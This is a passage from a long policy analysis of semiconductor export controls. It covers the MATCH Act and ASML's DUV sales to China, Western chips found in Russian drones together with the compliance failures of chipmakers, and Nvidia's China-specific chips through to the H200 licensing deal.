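A Japanese ban would not recover any of the American company's $60 million in lost sales. It would help the company only indirectly, by denying its rival money for research and a closer relationship with the customer. Dropping the American ban would restore the sales at once, so a company may ask for equal rules but prefer that Washington achieve them by relaxing its own. Whether it still supports the American ban if the allies refuse to match it shows whether it wants equal rules or weaker controls.

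ASML has argued against tighter limits on older machines. Its finance chief, Roger Dassen, said in October 2026 that the proposed American restrictions would speed up China's development of competing technology. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* makes a wider case against the limits, citing the industry's usual point that sales pay for research and the broker Bernstein's estimate that Chinese suppliers' share of their home market has already grown from less than a tenth in 2021 to more than a quarter in 2026. China also makes about two-thirds of the world's 28-nanometre chips, which go into cars and household electronics, and it needs DUV machines to make more.

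These arguments are serious, but the growth in Chinese suppliers' market share has two possible explanations. The controls may have pushed Chinese chipmakers towards local suppliers, or Beijing may have been replacing foreign equipment anyway, as it had planned before 2022. In the second case, continued sales would give ASML a few more years of revenue while helping China build factories. John Moolenaar, the Republican chairman of the House committee on China, predicts that Beijing will use ASML's machines to build its own industry and then push ASML out.

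Servicing is the more urgent dispute because it affects machines that China already has. ASML and Tokyo Electron keep staff at Chinese factories to calibrate machines and replace worn parts. McGuire thinks China probably could not keep its DUV machines running without ASML. ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?* reports that some experts expect the machines to fail within a year, but notes that most of the service engineers are Chinese and could work for the factories directly. Spare parts would be harder to replace than engineers, particularly for lithography. A pseudonymous lithography specialist told Hindustan Times that a ban could even help a Chinese competitor, which might hire ASML's local staff and take the abandoned machines apart. Nobody has tried withdrawing all foreign service from a fleet this large, so both sides are guessing about how quickly the machines would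 deteriorate.

### The MATCH Act

In April 2026 members of both parties introduced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act in both chambers of Congress. It is meant to bring allied rules up to the American level, through negotiation if possible and American law if not. The original bill gave officials 60 days to identify the relevant equipment and 150 days to reach agreement with allies, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion*.

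Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 8170*, gave the allies longer. Michael Baumgartner is the bill's lead sponsor in the House, and the Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 36 votes to 8. This version would work as follows:

1. Within 90 days, officials list the equipment and parts that China cannot make in large numbers at close to the quality of the market leader's. The list must include immersion DUV machines.
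2. Meanwhile, they ask allied governments to stop sales of that equipment across China, to refuse nearly all sales to advanced Chinese factories, and to require licences for servicing there.
3. After 240 days, they either certify that every allied supplier country has complied or name those that have not. They can extend the deadline once, by up to 60 days, for allies that are taking concrete steps.
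4. The Commerce Department then applies American controls to equipment from the named countries. Any American content brings a machine under the rule, however small the share.
5. Commerce may lift the controls for an ally that complies later, and must restore them if that ally relaxes its rules again. The whole Act expires after five years.

The Senate version has a shorter deadline of 150 days, with a possible extension of 90. Allies could have at most 300 days under the House text and 240 under the Senate's. The Senate version would also require officials to find that diplomacy had been exhausted and that further delay would seriously harm national security before imposing controls. An administration that wanted to avoid a fight with the Dutch could decline to make that finding, which would give ASML and the Dutch government another chance to lobby. The House version gives an administration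 much less discretion to delay controls in this way.

Baumgartner's text also protects American companies. Officials may not use the extension in ways that harm those companies' technological lead over allied competitors, and the Act cannot be read as requiring controls that the allies do not match. Companies can submit information to the review in confidence. But American firms would lose sales under the bill too, since Commerce would have to bar more of their equipment from China. Hindustan Times lists Applied Materials among the companies that would be affected and reports that it gets a larger share of its revenue from China than ASML does.

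Non-Chinese chipmakers got an exemption for factories they already own in China, such as the memory plants of Samsung and SK Hynix. An amendment also removed a ban on equipment for cryogenic etching, which works at very low temperatures. The change suited both Lam, an American supplier of such equipment, and Tokyo Electron, a Japanese one, but it is unclear who obtained it.

The MATCH Act's Senate sponsors include Republicans Pete Ricketts and Jim Risch and Democrats Andy Kim and Chuck Schumer. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, they present the bill as a matter of both security and fair competition. The Washington advocacy group FDD Action (2026) endorsed it on similar grounds. In November the chairmen of three House committees asked Congress to attach it to the annual defence bill.

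The Dutch government leads the opposition. Trade minister Sjoerd Sjoerdsma told parliament on November 26 that the Netherlands "will not have its policies dictated to it", as Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026) reports, and that the first priority was to remove the Act from the defence bill. On December 4 Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the Act unnecessary given existing agreements and promised a letter to Congress. German companies also stand to lose because Zeiss and Trumpf supply major parts of ASML's machines, as VietnamPlus' *Châu Âu lo ngại tác động từ dự luật của Mỹ* points out.

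ASML benefits from this diplomacy, as IO+ reports that up to $9 billion of its Chinese sales are at risk. But the Dutch government has its own reasons to object to a foreign legislature setting its export policy. It overruled ASML in 2019 and 2023, when it accepted the security case. The government also fears Chinese retaliation. China adopted decrees in 2026 that threaten to penalize foreign companies that break contracts to comply with foreign sanctions, so ASML could break Chinese law by obeying an American rule.

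Supporters and opponents of the MATCH Act draw different lessons from the Dutch decision in 2024 to take over licensing for two ASML models. Supporters can cite it as evidence that allies act once Washington claims jurisdiction. Amuse on X takes it as evidence that the president already has enough power and needs freedom to bargain. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* questions the bill's breadth and its effect on relations with Europe. ChinaTalk recalls that President Reagan tried to stop European companies from working on a Soviet gas pipeline in 1982, but European governments ordered them to continue and Reagan gave way within months. ChinaTalk still thinks the MATCH Act is less risky, because the allies have had years of negotiation and warning.

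The Act came close to passing in early December 2026. On December 3 Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to include it in the final defence bill, along with two bills on AI chips, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. He was the last congressional leader whose consent was needed. Both chambers still had to pass the defence bill, as they have every year for decades, and the president had to sign it. Hindustan Times attributes the sudden progress to anger at Nvidia over its chief executive's conduct, which had nothing to do with equipment makers. If that is right, the American companies may get equal rules mainly because of a rival industry's troubles in Washington.

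The foreign companies gained one late concession. Eastland reports that negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted machines in China and will instead let companies apply for American permission. The Senate text had called for officials to refuse such applications. Baumgartner's text only required a licence, although one of its reporting clauses seems to assume a presumption of denial. The concession's value to ASML will depend on how many licences BIS grants. If the president signs the bill in late December, the allies will have until the second half of May 2027 under the Senate's basic deadline, or the second half of August under the House's.

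## Western chips in Russian weapons since 2022

Equipment makers earn a large part of their revenue in China, so gaps in the controls there could reflect either the companies' interests or the difficulty of enforcing the controls. These explanations are easier to separate in the case of Russia, which bought a tiny fraction of the world's chips before 2022. Western chipmakers gave up very little when they stopped selling to Russia, yet their products kept turning up in Russian missiles and drones. Much of the explanation must lie in the companies' ability to comply with the controls and how hard they try to do so.

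### The controls and the shared list

When Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Britain, Japan and several other governments restricted technology exports to it. They acted outside the Wassenaar Arrangement, where, CSIS notes, Russia can block proposals on its own. BIS issued two foreign direct product rules aimed at Russia and its ally Belarus. By August 2024 it had put more than 1,000 organisations from over 35 countries on the Entity List for suspected links to Russia's military.

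The allies later agreed on a Common High Priority List of 50 types of goods that Russia needs for its weapons. *Russian CHP Imports Tracker* (Risinger and Hilgenstock, 2026) describes the list's six tiers. The top tier contains integrated circuits, which guide precision weapons and which Russia can't make itself. Lower tiers cover radio and navigation parts, simpler electronics, bearings and optics, test equipment, and computer-controlled machine tools. Each item has a six-digit customs code, so a bank clerk or customs officer can spot it on ordinary shipping papers without knowing about chips.

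### Why a $5 chip is harder to control than an AI processor

Suppose the 76 American parts that investigators found in one Russian drone cost $5 each on average, and AI processors cost $30,000 each. The American parts for 1,000 such drones would then cost $380,000, about as much as a dozen AI processors. Training a large AI model takes thousands of processors and a data centre to run them in, so a dozen would be of little use. Smugglers do get AI chips past the controls, but supplying enough to train a large model takes far more money than supplying parts for drones.

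Ordinary chips also pass through many more hands. Manufacturers sell them to distributors, who sell to smaller dealers and to factories that make anything from cars to washing machines. Russia imported $8.8 billion of high-priority goods from January to October 2023 in more than 800,000 transactions, which averaged about $11,000 each. No government has enough investigators to check them all. A sale to a distributor in Hong Kong is usually legal unless the seller knows the goods are going on to Russia. Under American rules, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability that they are, and officials can infer that awareness from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

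### What investigators found in the weapons

Several organisations have taken apart weapons recovered in Ukraine. American companies made most of the foreign parts in each of these counts:

| Published | What investigators examined | Foreign parts | American |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | Various weapons (RUSI, a British defence institute) | 450 | 318 (71%) |
| June 2023 | Various weapons (KSE Institute, Kyiv) | 1,057 | about two-thirds |
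| February 2024 | Various weapons (Ukraine's anti-corruption agency) | 2,797 | 2,007 (72%) |
| November 2026 | One Geran-4 jet drone | 98 | 76 (78%) |
| November 2026 | One Geran-5 jet drone | 115 | 81 (70%) |

Of nearly 2,500 parts analyzed, Analog Devices had made about 16%, Texas Instruments 15%, and AMD and Intel 5% each, according to Army Technology. These shares are by number of parts, so a cheap voltage regulator counts as much as a processor.

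Both 2026 counts come from *Russia's newest strike drones still depend on Western technology* (Shumlianskyi, 2026). The older Geran-2, by contrast, had shifted toward Chinese parts, which made up 65% of its foreign electronics by May 2026. Russia can evidently replace Western parts in a simple drone, but not yet in faster ones.

Chips bought before 2022 can't explain the newest finds. A Geran-4 drone shot down in August 2026 contained a diode attributed to Vishay, an American company, with the date code 2607, for the seventh week of 2026. The Kyiv Independent's *Freshly made European, American components found in Russian drones attacking Ukraine* (2026) reports that twelve parts in the wreckage had readable dates, all from 2024 or later and seven from 2026. Vishay said it had blocked all shipments to Russia in February 2022, but did not explain the diode. Vladyslav Vlasiuk, Ukraine's sanctions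 envoy, does not accuse manufacturers of supplying Russia directly. He says the parts go through three or four intermediaries, and wants manufacturers to control their distribution much more closely.

Some Western chips probably reach Russia inside other products. Shumlianskyi reports that the Russian drone factory at Alabuga has the flight computers for both jet drones made to order by a Chinese manufacturer, which uses some Western parts. An American chipmaker that checks its distributor's customer may therefore find a real electronics manufacturer.

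### How the trade moved

Direct exports of high-priority goods from the allied countries to Russia have practically stopped. Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that China's share of Russia's imports of these goods has risen from 25–30% before the war to about 75–85%. The Moscow Times (2026) reports a Bloomberg estimate of 90% for sanctioned technology. Hong Kong replaced the allied suppliers for processors and some other chips, so Risinger and Hilgenstock think most of those chips may still come from allied companies.

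It is less clear how much the total fell. An earlier KSE Institute study put Russia's imports of battlefield goods at $1.04 billion a month before the sanctions, $565 million in the first six months after them, and $932 million in January to October 2023, only 10% below the pre-sanctions level. Risinger and Hilgenstock, who work with the same institute, now find that imports fell by more than half for an extended period and never fully recovered. Their figure may overstate the fall because it adds up other countries' reported exports to Russia, and exporters who fear sanctions have a reason to hide such sales. The data also lack the United Arab Emirates and include only partial figures for Hong Kong, although Risinger and Hilgenstock estimate that the data capture 97–98% of the trade.

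*Trade Sanctions* (Egorov, Korovkin and colleagues, 2025) uses Russian customs records and finds that imports of sanctioned goods from the countries that had banned them fell by 55%. This figure measures the direct effect of the bans and does not account for substitutes from other countries, such as a Chinese bearing that a Russian factory uses in place of a German one.

But Russia pays more for the goods it gets. A Bank of Finland study, summarised by The Moscow Times (2025), found that the prices of export-controlled Chinese goods rose by 87% for Russian buyers between 2021 and 2024, and by 9% for buyers elsewhere. According to Ukrinform's *China raises prices on military-related exports to Russia due to sanctions*, Russia's spending on Chinese ball bearings rose by 76% over the same period while the volume fell by 13%, so the price per unit roughly doubled. Risinger and Hilgenstock find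 that by 2025 Russia was paying China about four times what China's other customers paid for high-priority goods. But the mark-up over world prices on all Russia's purchases was under 50% for most of the war. The controls made Russia's supplies more expensive, and probably smaller, but did not cut them off.

### What the Senate asked four chipmakers

In September 2023 the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, led by Democrat Richard Blumenthal, asked AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments how they kept their chips out of Russian weapons. It requested their compliance procedures, responses to reports of their chips in weapons, and data on exports to Russia and ten countries through which Russia might be buying. The subcommittee's majority staff published the results a year later in *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024).

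Together, the four companies exported more than 550 times as many chips to Kazakhstan in 2023 as in 2021. Their chip exports to Armenia rose almost twelvefold and those to Turkey 2.4-fold. The Kazakh increase is less dramatic than it looks because it implies a very low starting point, and Risinger and Hilgenstock find little evidence that allied exporters rerouted trade through Russia's customs union on a large scale. Exports to China and Hong Kong were far larger and fell each year. Most chips reach Russia through China and Hong Kong, so the diversion of even a small share of that legal trade probably matters more than the surge in exports to Kazakhstan.

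The staff also looked at trace requests. Conflict Armament Research, a group that documents captured weapons, sends a manufacturer the markings on a part and asks who bought it. The answer can identify the intermediary that passed the part on.

| | Replies to trace requests | Checks on distributors' export controls |
|---|---|---|
| AMD | After three to four months, with dates and buyers where known | Part of every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year |
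| Analog Devices | None to 20 requests by March 2024 | Part of every distributor audit, but not every distributor each year |
| Intel | 31 replies, after 1 to 14 months, some of little use | No routine audits for export controls |
| Texas Instruments | No findings sent by July 2024, after more than 100 requests | No routine audits for export controls |

Intel answered one request for the names of distributors that had handled a part by pointing to the public list of distributors on its website. Texas Instruments let customers buy chips online after ticking a box to confirm that they were not military users. When BIS asked about one such buyer who appeared to be supplying Russia, the company could show only that the buyer had ticked the box. In July 2023 an informant sent Texas Instruments the names of parts on their way to Russia and photographs of their packaging. The company investigated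 and blocked the customer, who had bought from its largest distributor, but did not audit the distributor.

BIS recommends that companies audit their whole export control programme every year, but none of the four companies did. The recommendation is not binding, and companies may decide for themselves how to comply. The staff harshly criticised some of them for doing "the bare minimum required by law", but in doing so conceded that the law required little.

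The companies disputed parts of this account or promised to do more. AMD said it audits in response to specific risks and had not identified any in its compliance department. Intel said it ran several audits and self-assessments each year and had new policies under review. Texas Instruments said its website tells buyers about the export rules and that it had begun screening customers against an additional database. Analog Devices said it planned to audit all its distributors every year and had contacted Conflict Armament Research in July 2024, after learning that the group was a trusted partner of the American government. All four said their direct customers were not the main source of the leaks.

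That last point is plausible, and a manufacturer has no contract with the third dealer in a chain. But one episode suggests that the companies could have seen more than they did. In early 2024 BIS gave each of them customs data to compare with its own sales records, and each found buyers who might be supplying Russia. Similar data had been on sale for months. AMD then ran a special report in its screening software and found 11 more such buyers.

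Better checks do cost chipmakers some revenue, in Hong Kong and other trading centres if not in Russia. Analog Devices set up a team to look for suspicious resellers, and it blocked $66 million of sales in the 2023 financial year, about half a percent of the company's revenue. Because that loss was so small, cost alone is a weak excuse for the companies that did less.

At a hearing in September 2024, Blumenthal told the companies' executives that manufacturers were "objectively and consciously failing" to keep their technology from Russia, as Defense One (2024) reports. In its next report, that December, the subcommittee called the Commerce Department's own efforts inadequate and asked for more funding, according to Fortune (2024).

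### Lawsuits and fines

In December 2025, lawyers for Ukrainian victims of Russian attacks filed five lawsuits in Dallas against Texas Instruments, AMD, Intel and the distributor Mouser Electronics. The plaintiffs allege that the companies sold chips to third parties they knew, or should have known, were supplying Russia (Curriden, 2025).

The companies expressed sympathy for the victims and asked the court to dismiss the claims. According to RBC-Ukraine's *"Криваві чипи" в ракетах РФ*, they argued that they had no part in planning the attacks, that Russia bought many of the components legally before 2022, and that private plaintiffs can't use Texas law to enforce federal export controls. They also objected that nobody had identified which part was in which missile. The plaintiffs answered that ordinary negligence law covers foreseeable harm, including harm from ignoring warning signs about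 who the final buyers are.

Judge Sidney Fitzwater dismissed the suits on July 1, 2026. Curriden (2026) reports that Fitzwater rejected the argument that federal law blocked such claims, but ruled that the plaintiffs had not shown how the companies' conduct caused their injuries. He let them revise their claims, and by late August the companies had asked the court to dismiss those too, according to *Ukrainians Still Can't Tie Cos. To Russian Missiles, TI Says* (Brewer, 2026). To prove causation, a plaintiff has to connect a chip in the wreckage to a particular sale. Trace requests are meant to obtain the same information, so the lawsuits may discourage companies from answering them.

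BIS has fined companies much less over Russia than over China. Since January 2025 it has imposed six corporate penalties involving exports to Russia, worth $5.6 million in total, according to figures from the law firm Gibson Dunn in YAC News' *U.S. chips made in 2026 found in Russian attack drone* (2026). Applied Materials paid 45 times as much for its sales to SMIC. The Justice Department closed its Russia sanctions unit, Task Force KleptoCapture, in February 2025. BIS's head, Jeffrey Kessler, told Congress that the bureau's total penalties rose more than 18-fold from 2024 to 2025, though $95 million of them came from one China case, against Cadence. The Russia fines may be smaller partly because many of the firms that divert goods are small trading companies. There is no sign that chipmakers asked for lighter enforcement.

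### Handing the checks to firms and banks

Governments lacked enough inspectors, so they asked companies to do more. In 2022 and 2023, BIS and the Treasury's financial crime unit published joint lists of warning signs for suspicious transactions. BIS also sends companies private letters. A "red flag" letter warns a company that a customer may have illegally passed on the same type of product before. A "supplier list" letter names firms that are on no public list but that BIS suspects of supplying forbidden buyers. The company should then investigate before it sells to those firms again.

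The European Union went further. Since March 2024, it has required exporters of high-priority goods to ban resale to Russia in their contracts with buyers in most non-allied countries. The clause gives honest distributors a reason to check their own customers, and gives the exporter a remedy if a distributor breaks it. But it binds only the first buyer, so it does little to stop resale through a chain of three or four intermediaries unless each passes the ban on to the next.

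Banks can follow such a chain more easily because every step involves a payment. They also have stricter legal duties. American banks must check their customers and report suspicious activity, and regulators fine them if they don't. Elina Ribakova of the Kyiv School of Economics told the Senate that several financial institutions asked for help after the KSE Institute published its 2023 findings on Western parts, while no chipmaker got in touch. The banks' legal duties are probably a large part of why they made more effort.

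In December 2023 President Biden extended the pressure to foreign banks with Executive Order 14114. Akin Gump's *New Executive Order Authorizes the Imposition of Secondary Sanctions* (2024) explains that the order allows the Treasury to sanction a bank that handles significant transactions for Russia's military industry, even unknowingly. A bank in Istanbul, for example, could lose access to dollars because of one customer's chip order.

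The Treasury's deputy secretary, Wally Adeyemo, later said that money flows between Russia and Turkey, the United Arab Emirates and Kazakhstan had declined (Psaledakis, Lawder and Shalal, *Exclusive-Treasury says US warning to banks slows Russia financial flows*). The Treasury was judging its own policy, using data that outsiders can't see. If payments had become much harder, the premium that Russia pays China might have risen, but Risinger and Hilgenstock found no immediate rise. CSIS's *The Russia Playbook Meets the Cuba Problem* concludes that each round of these sanctions moved the trade elsewhere without stopping it. The threat to banks seems to have disrupted particular routes, and Russia's suppliers found others.

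### Who lobbied on Russia

Lobbying disclosures might show traces of any effort by chipmakers to weaken the Russia controls. The Russia Program's *Russia-Related Lobbying in U.S. Congressional Disclosures*, a 2026 study from George Washington University, covers filings from 1999 to 2025. It counts each pairing of a client and a lobbying firm as one record per year. Clients without Russian ties account for 1,702 records, and clients with such ties account for 188.

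A total of 190 American clients lobbied on sanctions, and their filings peaked in 2022. Before then, the most active were businesses such as MasterCard, Visa and the US Chamber of Commerce, which mostly wanted to know how sanctions would affect them. About a quarter of the 190 had earlier lobbied on Russia's entry to the World Trade Organization, many of them hoping for more trade. After 2022, groups that wanted tougher sanctions became much more prominent, including Razom, a Ukrainian-American charity, and the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank. Russian-linked clients filed 43 records on sanctions. The state-controlled bank Sberbank said openly that it was exploring ways to get relief.

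The study names no chipmaker among the most active filers. That fits the view that the industry had little to gain from fighting these controls, but companies seldom state a position in these or other lobbying disclosures. In many of its filings, MasterCard wrote only "Russia trade sanctions" or something similar.

Companies' positions are much clearer on nuclear fuel, where American firms depended on Russia. Russia had about a fifth of the American market for uranium enrichment, the process that makes uranium usable in most reactors. Power companies such as Constellation and Entergy lobbied to keep buying Russian fuel, and in March 2022 their trade association, the Nuclear Energy Institute, pressed the White House to leave uranium out of any sanctions. Uranium producers, including Cameco and Energy Fuels, lobbied for a ban on Russian fuel, which would remove a cheap competitor.

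The United States restricted chip exports to Russia in the week of the invasion and banned imports of Russian oil two weeks later, but it did not ban Russian enriched uranium until May 2024. Congress also allowed waivers until January 2028 for power companies that could not find other supplies. The utilities' lobbying may have helped secure these waivers, although officials already had good reason to worry about reactors running short of fuel. Russian companies hardly needed to lobby themselves. They filed 6 of the 137 lobbying records on nuclear fuel, and American companies filed the rest.

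## Nvidia's chips for China, from the A800 to the H200

Chipmakers gave up little when they left Russia, but Nvidia had a large business in China to protect. Until early 2025 it protected that business mainly by designing chips that fell just outside each American rule and so needed no export license. Then BIS restricted the last of these chips, and Nvidia had to get the policy changed. In December 2025 President Trump agreed to let it sell the H200, a much more powerful chip than the reduced-performance one it had been designing for China.

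### Four chips and three rules

The October 2022 rule covered a chip only if it reached both of two limits. One was 4,800 for computing power, in the units that BIS later called total processing performance (TPP), and the other was 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's link to other chips. BIS evidently based these limits on the A100, Nvidia's 2020 data-centre chip. The A100 performs 624 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it a TPP of 4,992 (624 × 8), 4% over the limit, and its link runs at exactly 600 gigabytes per second.

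Nvidia therefore only had to slow the link between chips, as it did with the A800. A slower link hinders training one model across thousands of chips, but the A800 kept the A100's full 4,992 TPP, so it could calculate just as fast.

In October 2023 BIS dropped the link test, so the A800's 4,992 TPP now brought it under the rule. BIS also extended the rule down to 2,400 TPP for all but the least dense chips, and to 1,600 for chips with at least 3.2 TPP per square millimetre. Nvidia then designed the H20:

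- 296 trillion operations per second × 8 bits = 2,368 TPP, just 32 below the first limit
- 2,368 TPP ÷ 814 square millimetres = 2.9, below the density limit.

Tom's Hardware's *U.S. legislators criticize decision to resume Nvidia H20 GPU shipments to China* says the H100 is up to 6.69 times as fast as the H20, which matches the ratio of their TPP values (15,832 to 2,368). But the H20 moves data to and from its memory at 4,000 gigabytes per second, faster than the H100. Running a finished AI model often depends more on memory speed than on arithmetic, so the H20 was better at this than its TPP suggested. In April 2025 BIS told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence for the H20 and for any chip that matched its memory or link speed.

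The January 2026 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities*, also limits memory bandwidth, but BIS wrote it to let existing chips through. Officials consider licences for China case by case if a chip has less than 21,000 TPP and less than 6,500 gigabytes per second of memory bandwidth. The H200 has 15,832 TPP, the same as the H100, and would have fitted under a much lower limit. The MI325X, made by Nvidia's rival AMD, has about 20,900. BIS therefore seems to have set the TPP limit to admit AMD's chip and keep out Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation, whose B200 has about 36,000.

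| | TPP | Link (GB/s) | Memory (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule | Within January 2026 limits? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 | about 2,000 | Barred | Barred | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 400 | about 2,000 | Free | Barred | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 | 4,000 | Free | Free until April 2025 | Yes |
| H200 | 15,832 | 900 | 4,800 | Barred | Barred | Yes |

*"Barred" means that a sale to China needed a licence, which BIS would normally refuse.*

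A chip within the 2026 limits still needs a licence, and the rule does not allow for another chip made only for China, like the A800. It applies only to chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. It also caps a product's sales to China at 50% of its sales to American users, so the cap for a chip made only for China would be zero.

Nvidia can still design chips weak enough to need no licence. According to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent ordered more than 3 million of its RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards in 2026, at a combined list price of over $35 billion. That is far more than Nvidia has earned in China from the H200, whose approval required a presidential decision.

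### The H20: restricted in April, allowed in July

After the April 2025 letter, Nvidia warned investors of a charge of up to $5.5 billion for H20 stock and purchase commitments, and it later wrote off $4.5 billion. Designing the chip to stay within the thresholds had let Nvidia avoid asking officials for permission. But a chip designed for one market is hard to sell elsewhere, so a single letter could make the large stock Nvidia had built up almost worthless.

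Three months later the administration reversed itself and told Nvidia it would get licences. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, defended the reversal in almost the same terms as Nvidia. He argued that if China was not buying American chips, it would make its own and could "jump ahead" thanks to a monopoly at home (Semafor's *Debatable*, 2025).

In August the White House added the condition that Nvidia and AMD pay the government 15% of their revenue from these sales. The arrangement had legal problems, since the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and the Export Control Reform Act forbids fees for licence applications. Later that month Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, said the government had still not published a regulation requiring the payment, according to Fortune (2025). A few Chinese customers had licences by then, but Nvidia had earned nothing from H20 sales to China that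 quarter.

Nvidia had persuaded Washington to allow H20 sales, but they were hardly better the next quarter, at about $50 million, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA Posts Record Q3 on Blackwell Ultra, Eyes Strong Q4*. 15% of that would have been $7.5 million. In Climateer Invest's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025), Kress says that large orders "never materialized" because of geopolitics and growing competition in China. Beijing had meanwhile barred Chinese technology companies and state-funded data centres from buying Nvidia's AI chips, Business Day reports.

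### The H200 and the 25% share

On December 3, 2025, Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, discussed export controls with Trump and then met Republican senators. He said he supported export controls but thought the United States should sell China the most competitive chips it could. "We can't degrade the chips that we sell to China," he told reporters, because "they won't accept that", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Why is Nvidia’s CEO lobbying Republicans on AI chip sales to China?*. Five days later, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, and AMD the MI325X, in return for a 25% payment to the government (JD Supra).

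The government collects the money as an import tariff. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, says that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, explained the background to lawmakers in December 2026. According to Meeks, as reported in The New Republic's *Nvidia’s Top Lawyer Confirms Trump Put Our National Security for Sale*, Trump personally negotiated the government's share with Huang. Meeks says that Teter warned the company it could not lawfully just hand over profits, and that the administration then came up with the tariff.

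It works like this:

1. TSMC makes the chips for Nvidia in Taiwan.
2. Nvidia brings them into the United States and pays a 25% tariff.
3. An American laboratory tests a sample from each batch.
4. Nvidia exports the chips to the licensed buyer in China.

The tariff applies at the same performance thresholds as the export rule, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The export rule contains no mention of a payment, but it requires the chips to be tested in the United States and keeps the presumption of denial for chips shipped to China from anywhere else, so Nvidia can't avoid the tariff by shipping straight from Taiwan. The testing requirement serves security by confirming that the chips are no more powerful than Nvidia says, but it also lets the government collect the tariff.

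BIS issued the rule without inviting public comment. To get case-by-case review, an applicant also has to show that:

- the sales will not delay any order from an American customer, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users
- no military user will get the chips or remote access to them
- the buyer screens its own customers
- BIS has a list of the buyer's intended cloud customers in, or headquartered in, China, Russia and six other places
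- a buyer that rents out the chips will not pass on models trained on them to anyone the licence does not cover.

The capacity condition could be very strict. Nvidia makes the H200 on a manufacturing process similar to Blackwell's, so almost any new H200 for China might displace a chip for an American customer. How strict the condition is in practice depends on which of Nvidia's supply data BIS accepts. BIS says it will check the certifications, but it starts from the supplier's figures, as it does with TPP.

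### Edits from Alibaba and ByteDance

The public had no chance to comment, but Nvidia and some of its Chinese customers saw proposed conditions for H200 sales. The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback* describes a House Foreign Affairs Committee summary of Teter's closed-door testimony of December 2, 2026. According to the summary, the Commerce Department sent Nvidia the proposed conditions in early 2026. Nvidia asked Alibaba, ByteDance and perhaps Tencent and Baidu for their views, and they supplied edits. Teter then joined a call with several American agencies and told them the Chinese companies' position.

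According to the summary, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had given Teter the draft and asked him to use the call to present the Chinese companies' views. If so, Kessler knew that Nvidia was conveying its customers' wishes.

According to Boursorama, the Commerce Department replied that licensing agencies have long discussed proposed conditions directly with applicants, and that the resulting conditions were rigorous and protected national security. Agencies do consult industry, as BIS did on TPP, and this can help. A condition that no buyer can carry out is useless, and a cloud company's lawyers may know better than an official which customer records the company keeps. But these conditions were meant to restrain the buyers as well as the seller. A buyer asked to comment on checks of its own behaviour has a reason to call a strict check impractical, and officials in Washington may find it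 hard to tell whether that is true.

Freedom Bunker's *He Wants This To Go Fast* (2026) summarizes Semafor's reporting on some of Nvidia's requests. The draft would have required sellers to identify a buyer's cloud customers in advance and vet every purchaser of more than a few thousand chips. Teter called the cloud requirement a deal-killer, and Nvidia wanted vetting to start only at tens of thousands of chips, worth billions of dollars. On a January call with more than a dozen officials, Teter reportedly said he was in a meeting with Trump and Huang, and added, "He wants this to go fast." BIS replied that conditions often change in response to legitimate business concerns, and that the Departments of State, Defense, Energy and Commerce all sign off on the final version.

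Nobody outside the process knows whether officials adopted the Chinese companies' edits. The published rule requires a list of cloud customers only for eight places and contains no vetting threshold based on the number of chips, which looks closer to Nvidia's position than to the reported draft. However, BIS can put stricter conditions in the licences, which are confidential. Measuring what Nvidia and its customers gained would require comparing the January draft, the edits and a final licence.

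### Requested, approved and shipped

Brian Mast, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, used a power in the Export Control Reform Act to release the clearest figures on H200 licences. According to the committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026), companies asked to sell 3.4 million AI chips to China and BIS approved more than 879,000. The approvals run from December 2025 to May 2026 and cover AMD's chips as well as Nvidia's.

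BIS thus approved about 26% of the chips requested, but the share varied greatly by buyer. Eastland and Ford report in *US approved AI chip sales for China firms, including Tencent, Alibaba* that Alibaba got 75,000 of the roughly 950,000 chips it requested, while Tencent, Baidu and the carmaker BYD got everything they had applied for. Hindustan Times' *Nvidia and AMD cleared for massive AI chip exports to China* reports that Nvidia could sell 75,000 chips each to Alibaba and Tencent, and that AMD could sell about 75,000 each to a Tencent subsidiary and the ride-hailing company DiDi. Because the figure recurs so often, BIS probably capped each supplier's sales to each buyer at 75,000 chips, which would let a buyer double its allowance by applying through both suppliers.

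Critics concentrated on four buyers that the Pentagon has accused of links to China's military:

| | Chips approved | On the Pentagon's list since |
|---|---|---|
| Tencent | 150,000 | January 2025 |
| Alibaba | 75,000 | June 2026 |
| Baidu | 43,000 | June 2026 |
| BYD | 4,000 | June 2026 |

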